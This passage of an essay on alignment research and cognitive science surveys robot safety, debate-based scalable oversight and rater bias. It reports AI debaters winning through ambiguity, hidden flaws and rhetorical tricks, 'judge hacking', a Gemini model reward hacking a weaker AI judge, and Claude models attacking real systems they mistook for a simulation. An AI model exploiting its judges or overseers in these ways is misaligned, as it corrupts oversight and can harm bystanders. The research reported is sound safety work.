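A robot also has little time to think. If an arm moves at half a metre per second and the model takes two seconds to check an instruction against its rules, the arm travels a metre before the check is finished. The best constitution in Sermanet and colleagues' tests was about 300,000 characters long, which makes such checks slower. Smaller models and shorter reasoning save time, but *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced ASIMOV-2.0, found that they typically lead to more mistakes. Google DeepMind's approach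 in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) combines slow reasoning about whether an action is sensible with fast, low-level systems that prevent collisions. According to The Robot Report, the company also makes a model that runs on the robot itself to avoid network delays.

A robot's actions may affect people who never asked for its help. One ASIMOV question describes a recycling robot told to ignore a curious child and crush the rubbish with its gripper. The basic assistance game has one person and one robot, so the child matters only as much as the user cares about the child, and a user in a hurry may not care enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the problem of several people with competing aims to later work.

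Robotics has an advantage in its existing safety standards. Two of them, IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1, grade the reliability required of a safety function, such as one that stops a machine when someone comes too close. A benchmark score doesn't provide that kind of assurance. A robot that made 1,000 safety-relevant decisions a day and got 99% of them right would still make ten mistakes daily. *ARC* adds that passing a benchmark doesn't certify a whole system or establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

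### Whether software agents now face the same conditions

Language-model agents that work on live systems face some of these conditions even though they have no bodies. An agent can delete the only copy of a file or send an email that nobody can take back. It can also harm bystanders, as when Claude models attacked real organisations' systems, mistaking them for part of a simulation.

Sermanet and colleagues partly addressed that last problem by adding a reminder to the robot's prompt that the situation was real, not a simulation or a game, whatever the user's text implied. They tested it on seven driving situations in which an attacker had already tricked one model into issuing a dangerous command. A second model, with no constitution, recognised five of the seven commands as undesirable, and all seven when given the reminder and an instruction to reason step by step. Seven cases is a very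 small sample. The reminder would also be false in every simulated test the labs ran, and a model that learned this might stop believing it.

Software is usually under less time pressure than a robot. An agent can pause before it sends an email without causing an accident, so it is more reasonable to assume that stopping is safe for the agent than for Lena. But it is less reasonable to assume that the person judges correctly. Mrs M. knows whether her hip hurts, while a user who approves a long list of commands may not know what they will do. Developers can compensate with backups, limited permissions and trial runs on copies of the data, which limit the harm from mistakes much as a fence around a robot arm does. But they have no equally established standard for how often an agent may delete the wrong file.

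### Bodies without needs

None of this engineering depends on the claim that values come from having a body. The "robot" in an assistance game could be a program on a server. Even with a physical robot, engineers treat the body as a tool and a source of danger. Embodied theorists such as Man and Damasio, however, think a vulnerable body could give a machine a reason to care. Developmental roboticists take a position between the two, expecting a robot to acquire values through its own experience.

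The two approaches can lead to the same behaviour for different reasons. Liu and colleagues, who say that robots have no sentience, want humanoids to retreat to a safe place when people attack them, because damaged robots endanger people and cost money. A robot of the kind Man and Damasio propose would retreat because the damage was bad for the robot itself. If an owner wanted to dismantle the robot, engineers could switch off the retreat rule in Liu's humanoid, but they would have to overcome a built-in drive in Man and Damasio's robot.

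*Toward brain-trained humanoid robots* suggests "embodied alignment", in which humanoids are trained on signals from brain regions that people use to judge what is worth doing. Earlier experiments mostly recorded people as they watched a robot, and the paper would add signals that depend on the person's own body. Despite its name, the proposal relies on the human's body and doesn't require a robot with needs.

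An enactivist could reply that the models do poorly on physical constraints because they have never lived in a body. Engineers respond by training the models to respect those constraints. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* reports that extra training in reasoning produced the best results yet. If further training closes the gap, a machine won't need to be vulnerable itself to know how hard it can safely grip someone's arm.

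## What alignment teams ask of cognitive science: better human judgement

In the off-switch game, a robot should wait for a person's decision only if that person usually judges correctly. Training on human feedback similarly depends on human judgement, so alignment teams mostly want cognitive scientists to help them understand how often raters go wrong, why, and how to make them more reliable. Researchers who study embodiment think the sciences of the mind should have a larger role and help shape what kind of machine engineers build.

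### The call for social scientists

The request goes back to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, who were then at OpenAI. Their announcement of the paper said the company was hiring full-time social scientists. They started from the plan of asking people many questions about which action is better and training a model on the answers. This could go wrong even if the machine learning worked, because people are biased, lack expertise and can't think through very long problems, so their answers aren't always accurate.

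The right answer can also depend on the community. In a trust game, one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return. In some communities, the right thing may be to return at least half. Researchers could learn this by asking earlier players how much the second player should return, but not by asking how much most players do return.

Irving and Askell believe that a right answer exists even when people can't give it. They suggest defining it as what someone would say after others had pointed out their biases, given them all the knowledge in the world and let them think for as long as they liked. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell admit that it may not be well defined for real people.

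To get closer to it, they turned to debate, a method Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. Suppose one recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this exchange without having thought of passports beforehand. The researchers hope the most convincing argument will also be the true one.

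Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify the judge's existing tendencies, reducing bias in judges willing to correct it and increasing it in those who enjoyed having it confirmed. Debate might work only when judges are above some threshold of ability, and nobody knew whether people were above it.

AI systems couldn't yet hold such debates, so people played the debaters in early trials. In one, two experts argued about theoretical computer science, and even the layperson who was present believed the expert who was lying. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never noticed.

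In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the research that followed at OpenAI in late 2019. Dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or by building arguments with flaws too hard to find. To counter the ambiguity, the team used cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved earlier copy of its opponent. Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so people can't fully stand in for machines in these experiments.

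### Ratings as noisy measurements

Irving later took the idea to the British government's AI Security Institute. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, the institute's research agenda, describes a model that knows more than the people rating it. The raters have limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots, which put systematic errors into the training signal. The agenda also assumes that the model's outputs have an "in-theory knowable ground truth quality", even if nobody can see it immediately. On that assumption, researchers can treat a rating as a measurement:

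rating = true quality + bias + noise

Suppose Lena, the robot nurse, gives an explanation of a medicine that deserves 5 points out of 7, but every rater adds a point because it is long. Averaging many ratings removes random noise, but the average stays close to 6 however many people take part.

The institute describes the task as mechanism design, or choosing rules under which flawed judges produce a good result together. It asks whether to give confident raters more weight, pool several people's ratings or let raters talk before they rate. Raters given more time to reflect might produce better ratings, but they would produce fewer of them. Raters with an AI assistant might ignore its advice or follow it uncritically.

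Pooling helps only if people are right more often than not. Irving and Askell cite Condorcet's jury theorem, which applies to judges who make their errors independently. If each of three judges is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability:

3p² − 2p³

If each judge has a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote of three judges is right 65% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 98% of the time. If each judge's chance is 40%, those figures fall to 35% and about 2%.

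*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, another of the institute's plans, lists "good human input" as one of four things that would together make it possible to reward the right behaviour. The other three are debate, guarantees that training explores enough options, and a solution to arguments with hidden flaws. Cognitive scientists therefore have an important job in this plan, which is to study the human raters. The job does not include studying how a machine might come to care about anything, which is the developmental roboticists' subject.

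Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation. In a June 2026 interview, he said that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that there was no compelling evidence they would keep working as AI moved beyond human level.

### Five bottlenecks

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, extend the argument from rating to every stage of alignment, including choosing training data and overseeing systems at work. Irving and Christopher Summerfield are co-authors. They name five bottlenecks in human supervision, which could all affect someone who rates transcripts of Lena's work:

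| Bottleneck | How it could affect a rater |
|---|---|
| Biased and context-sensitive judgement | The rater prefers a longer explanation that contains nothing extra |
| Plural and contested values | Two raters disagree about overriding a refusal, and neither has made a mistake |
| Limited attention and throughput | The rater skims the last transcript of the day and misses a wrong dose |
| Limited counterfactual reasoning | The rater can't tell whether Mrs M. would have agreed if Lena had asked differently |
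| Expertise-limited verification | The rater doesn't know whether two drugs really interact |

Contested values don't fit the measurement formula, because a disagreement about values isn't necessarily an error. Better-trained or less tired raters would help with the other bottlenecks, but they might disagree just as much about Mrs M.'s refusal.

Expertise is a problem even when researchers break a task into smaller pieces. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that current scalable oversight methods assume one person can judge each piece correctly. But experts could disagree about a piece such as deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about whether the next model is scheming. Splitting the task still helps if each piece is easier than the whole, but how often this is true of alignment research is an open question.

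### How well debate works with human judges

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that researchers have rarely studied two likely problems in scalable oversight: people's tendencies to favour what they already believe and to trust machines too much. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, have since tested whether debate can overcome prior beliefs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about unfamiliar points of science and technology, such as whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them.

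The team ran five versions of the experiment with 507 people in total. In the basic version, each judge chose an answer, read a debate with three short turns per side, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single model argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong, while the judge asked it questions. Accuracy in that group fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

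The gain from debate is encouraging but smaller than it looks. The judges' accuracy was below 50% before the debate, so raising it to the level of random guessing would account for more than half of the improvement. After the debate, they were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

People have done much better in other experiments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that non-expert judges have reached up to 88% on difficult reading-comprehension questions. In several such studies, the debaters had read a text that the judge couldn't see. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps more when it supplies missing information than when it has to change someone's mind.

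They also tested some of the institute's ideas for combining judges. Weighting votes by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result among methods that kept all the judgements. Letting people discuss the debate after reading it did not improve accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after). Keeping only the judgements of people who were at least 85% confident raised accuracy to 75%, but discarded nearly three-quarters of the data, which would be expensive for a lab that needs many ratings.

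Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical tricks could sway human judges. For each of four detective stories with known culprits, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most versions, one of them used a trick: exploiting first impressions, relying on logical fallacies, adding needless jargon or going on for longer. The trick sometimes helped the true accusation and sometimes the false one.

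The 369 judges in the analysis each read one debate and could earn an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. If judges would otherwise have split evenly, a debater who used a trick would win about 59% of the time. The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7 to 11 points, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any one of them. Liu and colleagues had excluded 31 of the original 400 participants for reading implausibly fast or failing a question about the story, which shows that limited attention affects even a short paid task.

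The team kept a manipulated debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so the result applies to tricks that had already worked on at least one AI judge, not to ordinary bad rhetoric. But a debater trained to win would search for effective tricks much more thoroughly, so 8.6 points could underestimate the danger. Only one debater used tricks in each debate, though. Training would teach them to both sides, and nobody has shown whether the effects would then cancel out.

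*London Alignment Workshop 2026* reports a related finding by Konstantinos Voudouris, that debate can backfire when debaters exploit systematic biases in the judge. Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata set out this theoretical result in a 2026 paper on "judge hacking". It concerns debates that narrow a large question down to small claims. If an argument rests on 200 such claims and the judge is reliably right about 99% of them, a dishonest debater who can steer the debate needs to find only one of the two claims that the judge gets wrong.

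Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest that a varied jury could help, since its members are less likely to share a blind spot. Carro and colleagues' voting results are mildly encouraging, but their debaters argued for fixed statements and couldn't seek out the claims judges were worst at evaluating.

### The CogSci workshop

Seven years after Irving and Askell's appeal, Voudouris and colleagues proposed a half-day workshop for CogSci 2026. They wrote that cognitive science has had only a "limited role" in shaping advanced AI systems, although its researchers have studied the relevant questions for decades. The workshop was to have six talks and a session in which participants would draw up a research agenda.

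Its four questions cover more than the institute's agenda does. Two of them, how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones and what human feedback measures, continue the work on raters. Psychologists know, for instance, that adding an irrelevant third option can change which of the other two people prefer, but they have rarely tested such effects on ratings of long written answers.

The other two questions are what alignment should aim at and how dealing with AI changes people's values. If values change over time, as Voudouris and colleagues believe, a model could match people's values today partly because it has changed them. The institute's agenda assumes a knowable quality, but Voudouris, who works on its alignment team, doubts that the target is fixed.

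Marcel Binz of Helmholtz Munich agreed to give a talk called "Post-training makes language models less human-like". Labs use post-training to fit models to human preferences, so Binz's finding means that a model can become less like people even as it pleases them more. The finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the study of 14 open models in which training to follow instructions improved the match to brain responses, because a model could match brain activity more closely and human behaviour less closely. But it is a reason for caution about replacing human participants with a post-trained model to save money.

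Neil Bramley, a psychologist at Edinburgh, offered "Alignment as plumbing, partnering, or parenting". Plumbing describes the institute's work on raters well, which is meant to get human judgement into the model without losing or contaminating it. Partnering fits both research on people and machines that reason together and the bargaining methods of resource-rational contractualism. Parenting fits Alison Gopnik's proposal that people should help machines form their own goals.

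The choice between these approaches matters most when a machine disagrees with its raters. If Lena thinks Mrs M.'s refusal should stand and the raters want her to insist, a plumber would look for a fault in the training, a partner would ask for her reasons, and a parent would expect to let her decide one day. Most lab work today takes the plumber's approach, and looking for a fault first is the cautious option while nobody can yet check a system's values.

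### Whether there is a right answer to find

An enactivist would reject the "true quality" in the measurement formula. Enactivists hold that things are good or bad for a living being because of what it needs and is doing. Whether Lena treats Mrs M. well depends on what happens between them, and asking Mrs M. may change what she thinks. There may be no settled fact for raters to measure, and what the institute calls bias may sometimes be part of how people value things. Birhane and McGann's view of language as a shared activity also suggests that more raters or more time wouldn't fix the problem, because someone paid to compare transcripts has no part in the situation and nothing at stake in it.

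Irving and Askell accept some of this. They quote Robert Sugden's remark that a human being is not "a neoclassically rational entity" inside "an error-prone psychological shell". If there is no such inner entity, it is unclear what would determine how a person would answer if every limitation were removed.

The institute could reply that the quality of much of what models produce doesn't depend on anyone's view of it. Whether code runs or a dose is safe, for example, isn't a matter of opinion. Enactivists also need a notion of error, because a bacterium that swims towards poison has made a mistake by the standard of its own survival.

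Researchers can also detect some biases without knowing the right answer. Irving and Askell cite an experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 CVs in response to job advertisements, randomly giving each a White-sounding or African American-sounding name. The name changed an applicant's chance of a reply, which is a fault regardless of who deserved the job. Similarly, a rater who changes their verdict on Lena because a transcript has become longer, with no new content, has made a mistake that an enactivist could recognise too.

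These replies justify the institute's assumption for factual questions and plain inconsistency, but not for Mrs M.'s refusal, because a rater can consistently believe that nurses should overrule patients. The debate experiments can't help here either, because they all used questions with known answers. Irving and Askell foresaw that researchers would need such questions to test debate, while labs would want to use it on questions for which nobody has the answers.

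Even a factual answer key can be open to dispute. Carro and colleagues count it as true that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but whether that is true depends heavily on what one accepts as an organ. They wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

### When AI systems do the rating

Labs increasingly use AI judges, which are cheaper and faster than people. This changes the question for cognitive scientists, because some of the biases that matter are now the AI's. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

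Without debate, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. The longer period of reliability matters more than the two extra points, because a lab without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

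Debate needed a length limit to work. In early trials the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length, one of the biases that Liu and colleagues tried to exploit in people. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting objections to 150 words, though they acknowledge that some valid criticisms need more space. So the psychology of judgement is still useful without human raters, at least as a list of faults to look for.

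But results for human judges don't always hold for machine judges. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate on code and logic problems helped only if the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. Where debate failed, having a critic made judges much less likely to check anything, which resembles people's excessive trust in machines.

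A panel of AI judges is also less independent than it seems. Kenton and colleagues asked their judge eight times and averaged the votes, which reduces random variation but leaves any bias that all eight votes share. When Carro and colleagues had copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate, copies in a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than copies in a minority with a wrong answer corrected it. Discussion did improve the scores of seven-member panels made up of different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%, but these panels also had more varied personas, so the mix of models may not explain the whole gain.

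*Human-AI Complementarity* argues that people will have to stay involved because their values keep changing, and because they are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI on questions about those values. This is hard to reconcile with the institute's view that raters have moral blind spots, since people can't be mistaken about their values if they are right by definition. Reflective equilibrium would resolve the conflict by treating people as the authority on their values only after they have thought about them enough, but a lab can't wait for that before it trains a model.

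As AI judges replace human raters, people make fewer decisions, and those that remain include how to word a principle and which model should apply it. A careless sentence in the judge's instructions can do more damage than a rater's mistake in a single comparison, because it can affect every answer the judge scores. Cognitive scientists have studied mistakes in rating much more than mistakes in writing instructions.
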